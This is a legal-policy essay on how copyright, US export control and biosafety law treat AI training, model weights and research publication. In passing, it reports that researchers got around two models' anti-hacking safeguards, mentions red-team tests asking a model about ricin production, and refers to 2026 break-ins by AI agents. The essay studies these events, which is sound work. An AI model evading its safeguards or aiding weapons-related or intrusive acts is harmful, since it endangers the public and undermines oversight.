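A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a song lyric has 100 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%. If the model samples tokens according to those probabilities, it reproduces the whole lyric with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per token, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or more than one in three. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court I found that the probabilities for memorised lyrics were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics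 memorised by ChatGPT*.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On November 11, 2025, the court held that the models' weights contained copies of the lyrics and that the text and data mining exception did not cover those copies. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, section 44b covers copying to assemble the training material but not copying during training, because training does more than prepare for mining. The judges distinguished the case from LAION's because memorised lyrics remain in the finished model and serve no further analysis.

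*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, objects that the court treated statistical patterns as if they were fixed copies. The objection isn't persuasive for lyrics that a simple prompt can recover. A compressed music file is also a set of numbers that looks nothing like a song, and it is still a copy. The objection is stronger against the ruling on training, because a court could hold that memorised lyrics are copies and still apply the exception to training that memorises nothing.

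A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached a very different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of a work or had once contained one. The judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained such a copy, but later gave Getty permission to appeal.

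The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because the Munich court had evidence that particular lyrics could be recovered from the models, whereas Getty did not contend that the weights stored its photographs. An English court might well decide differently about a model that had memorised a picture.

Neither judgment settles the matter for the EU. An appeal against the Munich judgment is listed at the city's Higher Regional Court. In a later case, the same Munich court ordered a defendant on July 31, 2026 to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth to train a music generator (LG München I, 2026). The order applies to training in the United States.

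*Like Company v. Google*, which a Hungarian publisher brought over the Gemini chatbot, is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. In his opinion of November 3, 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges to reject the two questions about training as inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Cornelißen reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) that Szpunar answered the questions anyway, taking the view that Article 4 usually permits training on protected works, but not on material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

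That is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's position on training. An opinion does not bind the judges, although they often follow one. Szpunar also reserves the right to refine his views on the hypothetical questions, including the status of the trained model. The Court has not yet ruled.

### A university that posts its weights

A German university that trains a language model on its library's digitised books and posts the weights could have two problems if a court followed *GEMA*. First, section 60d uses the same definition of text and data mining as section 44b, so the research exception might not cover the training either. Second, if the model had memorised passages from protected books, posting the weights would distribute copies of those passages, which the exception does not allow even for scientific purposes, and people who downloaded the weights would be making copies too.

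Under Szpunar's approach the first problem would probably disappear, since his reading of text and data mining should also apply to Article 3. The second problem would remain if weights can contain copies. The university could reduce the risk by removing repeated passages, which models memorise most easily, from the training data and by testing whether prompts can make the model reproduce long passages of the originals, but it would have to do this before release. It might also share the weights only with named research partners, relying on Germany's rule for joint research.

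A hosted demo would keep any copies on the university's server, but the university would risk being held responsible for the demo's output. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for lyrics that its models produced in response to simple prompts, though responsibility can pass to a user who provokes the output. A university running a demo would be in much the same position.

An English university has more freedom to release a model. British law permits copying for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research, but it forbids passing the copies to anyone else without permission. If the weights contain no copies, as in *Getty*, that ban does not apply to them, and the university may post the model even though it could not post the books. But people in Germany can download the model too, and a German court would apply German law to copying there.

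### Universities as suppliers to companies

Rosati fears that companies will use Article 3 to get around opt-outs. A company that trains a commercial model under Article 4 must leave out works whose owners have reserved their rights, but a research organisation relying on Article 3 need not. The company could let a university partner do the copying and then use the result, which critics call data laundering. Rosati, writing before the appeal judgment, also thought that the Regional Court had accepted with too little scrutiny that LAION was a research organisation, and had confused data mining with AI training.

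The usual reply is that public release serves science. Other groups can check an open dataset or build on it, even if they could never afford to make one, and publicly funded researchers often have to share their results. A rule that withdrew the exception whenever a company used the result would penalise researchers for what others do with their work, and would encourage them to keep results private or share them only with favoured partners.

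The reply works well for LAION-5B because the dataset contains only links. A company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself and needs its own legal basis to do so, and a photographer's opt-out can still stop it. But a company that downloads trained weights may never need to copy the original works. If the weights contain no copies, an author who opted out has no further chance to object, even when the model competes with the author's work. The charge of laundering is therefore much stronger for open weights than for the dataset in the Hamburg case.

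The directive's safeguard against company control does little about this, because it applies only when a company has both decisive influence and preferential access. Public release removes the preferential access, at least formally, since the sponsor downloads the same file as everyone else. In practice, the sponsor may be one of the few organisations with enough computing power to use a large model.

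Compensating rightsholders might be better than restricting release. Rosati concludes that licensing is unavoidable, including for training done in the name of research. Ostendorff (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht*, examines whether open training datasets count as a scientific purpose and proposes new rules for section 60d and compensation under the general mining exception. Such compensation could let researchers publish freely while companies pay for the commercial copying that follows. But to cover companies that only download weights, it would have to be based on use of the model rather than on copying.

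## Export control, where publication creates the exemption

The Regional Court in Hamburg treated free release as evidence that LAION was doing research, while American export control makes openness the condition for the exemption. Export control restricts which foreign countries and people may receive goods, software and knowledge that could help an adversary. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly cover items with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and military technology.

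Showing a controlled file to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, give the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares AI prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian. The rule applies to most international students but not to permanent residents. Without an exemption for research, a laboratory with students from six countries might need several licences before its members could discuss an experiment.

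An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, and most things not on it can go to most countries without a licence. They still need one for some embargoed countries, for certain weapons-related uses and for many of the organisations on the Entity List, a blacklist that includes several Chinese universities. None of these limits apply to something outside the EAR altogether, such as a published paper.

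### From secrecy to openness

In the early 1980s the U.S. government used export rules and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, according to Physics Today. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American research for military use. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

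President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 followed in September 1985. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985) defines fundamental research in nearly the words that BIS still uses and contrasts it with proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded work, the agency paying for it had to classify it, and had to consider classification before awarding the grant. The policy had no category for research that was unclassified but too sensitive to share.

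NSDD-189 left two gaps. Agencies could review research already under way for possible classification, which Physics Today called a loophole. The directive also allowed restrictions under existing statutes, and export control rests on a statute. NSDD-189 is therefore why the export rules exempt open research, but a researcher who breaks those rules can't rely on the directive alone.

Under an older version of section 734.8 of the EAR, reproduced in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), research at an accredited American university normally counted as fundamental. The present wording, introduced by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), no longer gives universities special treatment, although the ITAR still do. The University of California tells its researchers that "actual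 and intended openness" is now the main test.

### The conditions in order

Section 734.8 exempts research from the EAR before publication, and section 734.7 exempts the published results. Under section 734.8, technology or software is outside the EAR if it comes from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research as fundamental if the researchers intend to publish, whether or not a journal accepts it. A foreign doctoral student can therefore work on a model's weights during training, provided the group intends to release them.

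The intention to publish has to cover the weights as well as the paper. BIS applies the rule to the particular technology or software that a researcher decides to hold back. A group that plans to publish its method but keep its weights would have an exemption only for the method.

The researchers must also be free to publish. They lose this freedom if they accept restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, for example in a contract that lets a sponsor veto the paper. A company's own laboratory may have trouble qualifying for the exemption if managers decide case by case what its scientists may release. The results qualify again once all the restrictions expire or the parties remove them.

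Review before publication does not always count as a restriction. A sponsor may check that a paper does not reveal the sponsor's confidential information or, as long as the delay is temporary, that it does not compromise patent rights. The University of California warns that the research stops being fundamental if the sponsor will also consider whether to withhold the results. Government scientists may go through their agency's review system. Researchers who voluntarily show their work to the US government before publication keep the exemption if they then release it in line with the review. An AI team worried about a biological dataset can therefore ask for a government opinion without losing the exemption by asking.

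The exemption covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a chip designer lends a university confidential documents about a controlled processor so that a group can train models faster, the group may publish its training method, but the documents stay controlled, and showing them to a foreign student may require a licence. Physical items are not exempt either, because both sections cover only technology and software. A group could post a model publicly and still need a licence to send the chips it was trained on to a partner abroad.

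### Controls on weights in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the first export control specifically for model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, to any foreign destination. Organisations based in certain allied countries could use an exception, but BIS would presume against granting licences for most other destinations. The rule also covered weights that foreigners produced with American-controlled chips. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria.

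Published weights were exempt however powerful the model was. Two further exclusions depended on what others had published:

- A closed model built from published weights was free if the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- A closed model was also free if its training used fewer operations than that of the most powerful published model.

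ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the threshold could rise over time. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would no longer be controlled. BIS reasoned that adversaries had no incentive to obtain a closed model weaker than one they could download, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an online essay that quotes the agency's explanation. BIS also judged that the benefits of letting developers publish open weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" suggests that BIS saw the exemption as a policy choice it could revisit.

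The rule's security conditions show the contrast between closed and published weights especially clearly. AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes the requirements for data centres that wanted approval to receive large numbers of chips. They had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices, in buildings with no windows in the server area and with constant patrols or an intrusion detection system. They also had to limit how fast information could leave through any interface, so that nobody could slowly extract the weights. The conditions end by stating that none of them prevents the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could therefore have breached the conditions by storing controlled weights on a shared server, but not by intentionally publishing them.

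None of this took practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to withdraw the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before it was due to apply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The text remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the new rule took effect on November 19. The new rule covers chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. In late 2026 the United States therefore has no general export control aimed at model weights.

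The Commerce Department can still impose export controls on a single company. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) links the letter to reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal letter, which expressly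 covered deemed exports.

Mayer Brown calls the directive's legal basis novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software on someone else's server is not an export, because the user never receives the software. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the directive.

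The June letter relied partly on a power over items "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so under that power the government could stop a company from letting a Canadian use a chatbot, but not if the company had already published the model's weights. Commerce also cited a statute on emerging technologies, whose limits are less clear.

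### Why gated weights may fail the test

Under section 734.7, something is published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Gated access to model weights often imposes such a restriction. A group worried about misuse may approve each applicant and make them promise not to pass the file on. That promise is the main point of the gate, but it also means the weights don't legally count as published.

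Section 734.8 probably does not help the group. The group could argue that nobody imposed the restriction and that the reason for it was safety, whereas the definition mentions only restrictions accepted for proprietary or national security reasons. But BIS's note on withheld results applies whenever a researcher or institution decides to keep technology restricted, whatever the reason.

Not every gate has this effect. The examples of publication in section 734.7 (eCFR) include subscriptions open to anyone who wants one. A form that collects an email address and then gives everybody the file looks much like a subscription, so long as recipients may share the file. The examples also include sending material to researchers who are doing fundamental research, if the sender intends it to become public once a journal or conference accepts it. The material can be a dataset, an algorithm or any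 "other representation of knowledge", which is probably wide enough to include weights. A group can rely on this example for a private trial before open release, but not for a permanent gate.

| What the group does with its weights | Likely position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Posts them and lets anyone pass them on | Published, so outside the EAR |
| Asks for an email address, gives everyone the file and allows sharing | Probably published |
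| Sends them to other researchers before a planned public release | Probably outside the EAR |
| Approves applicants and forbids them to share the file | Probably subject to the EAR |
| Keeps them and publishes only the method | Method outside the EAR, weights probably subject to it |
| Keeps them on a server and offers a demo | Weights probably subject to the EAR, but BIS's older opinions do not treat remote use as an export |

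Models released under a licence fall between these cases. WilmerHale thought many open-weight models would not be subject to the 2025 control, "depending on the terms of their license". Terms that limit whom people can give a model to conflict directly with the wording of section 734.7, unlike terms that limit what people do with it. Research-only licences often include both kinds of term.

For large models, the 2025 rule would have restricted private sharing much more tightly than publication. Suppose a research consortium had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations when nobody had published a bigger one. It could have posted the weights publicly without permission, but offering them only to fifty vetted safety researchers who promised not to share them would have required a licence or an exception for each foreign recipient. Smaller groups would not have needed a licence either way. A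 university that fine-tuned a published model with 6 × 10¹⁷ operations could have restricted access to its version, because it would have used about one 17-millionth of the 10²⁵ operations allowed for extra training.

Because no control on weights is now in force, the problem is mostly confined to embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and weapons-related uses. A group that approves an application from a university on the Entity List may need a licence to send the file, even though the university could lawfully have downloaded the same file if the group had posted it openly. The group might argue that its weights are not "technology", since the EAR use that word for information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown makes a similar point about the Anthropic letter, which did not identify any such item. The argument is respectable, but the 2025 rule had put weights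 in the technology category, and a university's export office would be unlikely to rely heavily on the argument.

So far as the export rules influence behaviour, they push a cautious laboratory towards either publishing everything or keeping the weights and treating them as controlled. An explicit provision for vetted research access would be a simple fix with little downside, because the people it covered could already have received the weights under an open release.

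### Screening a benchmark of hazardous knowledge

The same difficulty affects datasets such as the WMDP benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a group of academics and consultants released in 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity test a model for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. A model that scores badly after researchers have tried to remove such knowledge has probably lost some of it.

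One public test of dangerous knowledge covers neighbouring or preliminary knowledge and avoids the most dangerous steps, because people might learn from the questions. Specialists checked the questions, and the test's makers removed sensitive material before posting the rest. They also considered whether the release complied with two sets of American export rules, the EAR and the ITAR.

Posting a dataset publicly is enough to make it published under the EAR, and so exempt from them. The ITAR are stricter, because their "public domain" exclusion covers only information released in certain listed ways, and the State Department has long held that some technical data need government approval before anyone posts them online. A question about making a weapon from a pathogen could need that approval. An export review also matters before release, when foreign co-authors read drafts.

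The questions that reviewers remove have less legal protection than the ones they keep. Nobody intends to publish them, so neither section of the EAR protects them, and sharing them with a foreign colleague could be a deemed export if they contain controlled information. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the same problem in company safety testing. Red-teamers might ask a model how to produce ricin, then record how well it answers. Because the company keeps the results confidential, the exclusions for published information and fundamental research generally do not apply. Getting a licence can take a month or more, but companies try to finish such tests within weeks.

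The practical burden varies widely. The EAR require no licence to share some biological technology with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons, while the ITAR require authorisation for nearly everyone. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomfield and colleagues want a narrow exception for approved evaluators, with records that the government can inspect. They also see some value in the present rules, because a company that might be liable if its chatbot gives controlled information to foreigners has a reason to test it first.

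### Encryption code and gun files

Publication does not free everything. Section 734.7 makes two exceptions, and both concern files that a computer or machine can use directly.

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to post strong encryption code online, because anyone who ran it could hide messages from American intelligence. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the requirement. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, was speech, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. The government had also told Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, that he could export a printed book chapter containing encryption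 code but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech and sent his case back to be considered under the relaxed rules.

Under section 742.15(b), encryption source code leaves the EAR when it is publicly available, but if the code uses non-standard cryptography, the publisher must first email the code's web address or a copy to BIS and the National Security Agency. Before 2021, this requirement also covered standard cryptography. Code counts as publicly available under the section even if companies must pay a royalty to sell products based on it, which may help AI developers whose licences charge for commercial use.

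The second exception covers files for making guns. In 2013 a Texas group, Defense Distributed, posted files for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer, and the State Department told it to take them down. Years of litigation followed without a final ruling on whether such files are speech. When the government moved most civilian firearms to Commerce's rules in January 2020, it added a paragraph that keeps certain files controlled even after they are posted. The paragraph applies to files that are "ready for insertion" into a machine that can make a firearm, or its frame or receiver. A drawing or description of the same gun can still count as published.

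The gun rule is the closer precedent for weights because a weights file is ready to run, whereas a paper about a model, like the drawing, takes skill and equipment to use. If BIS wanted to control the most dangerous open models, it could add a similar paragraph for weights above a stated capability, or copy the milder encryption rule and ask developers to notify it before posting.

A ban would face a constitutional challenge. *Bernstein* and *Junger* both relied on the fact that programmers use source code to communicate with each other. Nobody writes or reads billions of weights this way, although researchers do exchange them to share results. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless. A notice duty would be much easier to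 defend. The Dutch authorities went further than either exception when they once required an export licence for a scientific paper about a bird flu virus.

### Whether AI law should copy the rule

There is a good case for exempting published research from AI regulation on the same terms. An official can check whether a file is online and what its licence permits, but cannot easily tell whether a laboratory's only aim was science. A publication test also treats universities and companies alike, and it rewards laboratories that let others examine their work. It would also spare university groups the dispute over whether an upload counts as supply on a market.

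The alternative, controlling publication directly, would have serious drawbacks. Export controls on open models would force developers to verify who their users are, "destroying the core of open access", in Just Security's words, and would do little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments drop export controls that miss their aims and keep a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely. American controls would also leave foreign developers free to publish unless rules on American technology applied to them.

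The obvious objection to the exemption is that publication ends control just when the artifact becomes most widely available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of models that cannot be recalled once released. Khawam (2026) suggests in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Losing control at publication is a reason to act beforehand, but the present exemption mostly rules that out.

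The exemption is justified for a file already on thousands of computers, because requiring a licence for the next copy would achieve almost nothing. But it also covers the person who posts the first copy, when control is still possible. NSDD-189 defends this for scientific papers by citing the benefits of open exchange and the small contribution of universities to Soviet technology. The Corson panel studied knowledge that a foreign engineer would have had to turn into a working device, so its findings offer little guidance on an artifact that works as soon as someone downloads it.

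Export control also has a narrower purpose than AI safety law. It is meant to keep things from particular foreigners, which is pointless once everyone has them. A law meant to prevent accidents, fraud or biological attacks has more reason to apply as the number of users grows. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* draws this distinction in arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That seems the better position. A regulator could exempt papers, methods and ordinary code, as the export rule does, and still require a developer to test a very capable model before posting its weights.

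The political argument in 2026 has mostly been about whether to restrict open models at all. After officials accused Chinese developers of copying American models through their outputs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter opposing broad limits. Neither position would help the group that wants to share its weights only with fifty vetted researchers.

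## Biosafety, where containment carries the exemption

American export control exempts research that is open to the public, whereas laws on genetically modified organisms are most lenient while the organism stays contained. The researcher's motive and type of institution hardly matter. In the EU, a professor needs written permission to sow an experimental genetically modified maize plant in an open field, while a company that grows harmless engineered bacteria in a sealed tank for profit may only have to notify the authorities once.

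### Contained use and deliberate release in the EU

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, at every stage from culturing to disposal. EPA Ireland's *Contained use of GMOs* describes containment as the use of physical barriers and notes that Irish law extends the same rules to modified plants and animals.

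Whoever runs the laboratory must assess the risk and put each activity in one of four classes. If the class is in doubt, the stricter one applies unless the authority accepts evidence for a lower one. When someone deliberately releases an organism from containment, the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) applies instead. Part B covers releases for purposes other than marketing, mostly field trials, and Part C covers products.

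| Activity | What the researcher or company needs |
|---|---|
| Contained use, class 1 (no or negligible risk) | One notification before first using the premises, then a record of each risk assessment |
| Contained use, class 2 (low risk) | A further notification; work can start at once in premises already notified for this class or a higher one, and otherwise after 45 days unless the authority objects |
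| Contained use, classes 3 and 4 (moderate and high risk) | Written consent, which the authority must give or refuse within 45 or 90 days |
| Experimental release (Part B) | Written consent, on which the authority must decide within 90 days |
| Placing on the market (Part C) | Written consent for up to ten years, after other member states have had a chance to object |

Contained research is therefore exempt from the rules on release but not from supervision. Authorities inspect the laboratories, and the riskier ones need an emergency plan before work begins. Article 2(8) of the AI Act requires no such supervision of laboratory work on a model.

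For a field trial, the applicant must submit a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority consults the public. The release may begin only with the authority's written consent, so the applicant must wait even if the authority misses its deadline. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a real-world test of a high-risk system normally counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. After the field trial, the researchers must report what they learned about risks.

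Under Part C, a modified organism intended for release cannot go on the market without first undergoing satisfactory field tests. This is the "step by step" principle in the preamble. Researchers reduce containment and increase the scale gradually, and take each new step only if their evaluation of the earlier ones supports it.

An escape from a laboratory is unintentional, so it does not count as a deliberate release. The contained-use directive covers escapes separately, under its rules on accidents, which it defines as significant and unintended releases that could endanger health or the environment. The laboratory must immediately tell the authority what happened, which organisms escaped and in what quantity, and what it has done in response. The member state then informs the Commission, which keeps a register. The AI Act has no comparable rule for tests of unreleased models, so lawyers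 discussing the 2026 break-ins by AI agents had to argue about "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

EU lawmakers are reconsidering how engineered microbes are approved for the market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make market consents for these microbes unlimited in time and create a faster procedure for low-risk ones. The Commission reasons that microbes take much less time to develop than plants and that products could be obsolete before they reach the market. The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* reports that member states agreed their negotiating position in June 2026. Parliament voted in November to loosen the rules, and *GM microbes* (2026), by the campaign group Save Our Seeds, presents the vote as weakening protection despite scientists' warnings. The Commission's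 explanation of its proposal describes changes to Part C only, so the boundary between contained research and release would not change.

### When supply is not market placement

The release directive defines placing on the market as "making available to third parties", whether or not anyone pays. The AI Act also covers free supply but adds that it must happen in the course of a commercial activity. Without that condition, a university biologist cannot argue that a gift to a colleague is too academic to count. The directive protects scientific exchange through three exceptions instead. Supply is not market placement when the recipient gets:

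- modified microbes for activities under the contained-use rules, including from culture collections;
- other modified organisms, such as plants or mice, exclusively for work under equally strict containment;
- organisms exclusively for experimental releases that comply with Part B.

Whether giving someone an engineered organism counts as placing it on the market depends on what the recipient will do with it and where. If a laboratory in Leuven sends an engineered bacterium to one in Lyon, it is not placing the bacterium on the market, because the bacterium stays in containment and the Lyon laboratory has its own duties to notify, assess and contain. If the Leuven laboratory gave the same bacterium to a gardening club, it would be placing it on the market, even if the club had only a few members.

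Culture collections are biology's closest equivalent to a site that hosts models. They store thousands of strains and send samples to laboratories on request. Under this exception, they can supply modified microbes without market consent because their customers work under containment. A public model repository has no assurance that its users will contain what they download.

With similar wording, the AI Act would be clearer about model weights. Posting them for anyone to download would count as placing them on the market, even if a non-commercial university did it, while sending them to a laboratory with suitable security would not. At present a research group can dispute both points, as the arguments over academic uploads and Article 2(6) show.

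### American rules on microbes and weakened strains

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) draws a similar line for microbes that combine genetic material from different genera, which it regulates under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A company normally has to notify the EPA before making such a microbe commercially. Research inside a contained structure is exempt if a technically qualified person chooses the measures for containing and killing the microbe and the laboratory keeps records. Researchers must apply at least 60 days before an outdoor trial and wait for approval, though the rules are lighter for a few well-studied microbes. These rules apply only to commercial research, but a project counts as commercial if a company directly funds any part of it. This funding test is harsh on joint projects, but it is much easier to apply than the AI Act's "sole purpose" test.

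Most academic laboratories are instead bound by their funder's rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, requires institutions, as a condition of their grants, to follow its guidelines on engineered genetic material and to have a biosafety committee. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work. According to NIH's summary of the draft (2026), institutions would have to report any loss of containment that could put the community at risk, and every incident in the two highest-security types of laboratory. The new policy would also be a condition of grants. Comments closed on October 19.

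Stricter law applies to select agents, which are listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Laboratories must register before holding them, the government vets the staff, and transfers between laboratories need prior approval. But researchers often work with weakened strains, for instance to develop vaccines, and these may be harmless enough to leave unregulated. Under the eCFR text, a laboratory can request an exclusion by submitting scientific evidence that a strain poses no severe threat. If officials agree, they add the strain to a public list, and other laboratories may use it without following the select-agent rules.

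The exclusion lasts only while the strain stays weak. If anyone manipulates it in a way that "restores or enhances its virulence", the result is a select agent again. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* confirms that this applies under all three sets of regulations, which cover human, animal and plant health. The duties fall on the person who made the change, not on the scientist who produced the weakened strain. The wording does not mention intent, so someone who restored virulence by mistake would also have a regulated organism.

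### The H5N1 papers

Keeping a virus inside a laboratory does not prevent the release of what researchers learn from it. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely spread between people. Both groups worked in high-containment laboratories. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

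The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, reviewed the manuscripts. In December 2011 it announced that it had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main findings but omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this, but the journals were willing to comply if the government found a way to give the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

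Nobody built the system for sharing the details. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mainly flu specialists, favored full publication after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to set up restricted access quickly. At the end of March the board considered revised manuscripts, which explained the risks and benefits more fully, and reversed its position. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

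A third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, so the votes only weakly support the common claim that the affair proved scientific results cannot be contained. A more practical problem was that no institution was ready to decide who should have access, and flu research was too urgent to wait for one. American export rules would have added another obstacle. Details that a group deliberately withholds can lose the exemption for fundamental research, so sharing them with some foreign flu laboratories, which were among those that most needed them, might have required a licence. An AI laboratory that wants to share weights only with vetted researchers has the same two problems.

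### A licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government used export control more directly. EU rules on dual-use goods, which member states enforce, cover certain pathogens and the technology for producing them. The government considered Fouchier's manuscript to contain such technology, so it treated sending the manuscript to *Science* in Washington as an export. Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest in April 2012, and the government granted it that month. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court over whether it had needed the licence.

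Two exemptions in the EU rules might have applied. One covers basic scientific research, defined as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". The other covers technology already in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch district court held that neither applied. It read the exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop weapons from spreading. It found that the research had a practical aim and that the manuscript contained information earlier publications had not revealed. An appeal court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside on procedural grounds in July 2015, without deciding whether a paper like Fouchier's needs a licence.

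The EU exemption for the public domain protects authors less than the American rules do. American researchers need only intend to publish, whereas the EU definition refers to technology that has already been made available without restrictions. A manuscript being submitted to a journal does not yet meet that definition, so on a literal reading the author needs a licence to publish it, even though publication would make the licence unnecessary. The district court's approach to practical aims would also exclude much of AI safety research from exemption. A group that collects a model's answers about pathogens to improve the model's safeguards has a practical aim, so it could need a licence to submit the dataset to an American journal if the answers contain controlled technology.

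### American policy on dual-use research

The US government issued its first oversight policy for dual-use research of concern in March 2012, as the board was reconsidering the flu papers. The term means life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins. The government added rules for research institutions in 2014 and for enhanced pandemic pathogens in 2017.

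In May 2024 the government combined these into one policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. Institutions had to identify work of concern and agree with the funding agency on a plan to reduce the work's risks, including how to communicate the results. Experiments likely to produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen needed further review by the funding department. For purely computational work, including AI models trained on biological data, the policy only encouraged oversight.

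On May 5, 2025, the day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, broadly meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. In the resulting June 2025 notice, quoted by the University of Maine, NIH said it would terminate support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such work at least until the new policy applied.

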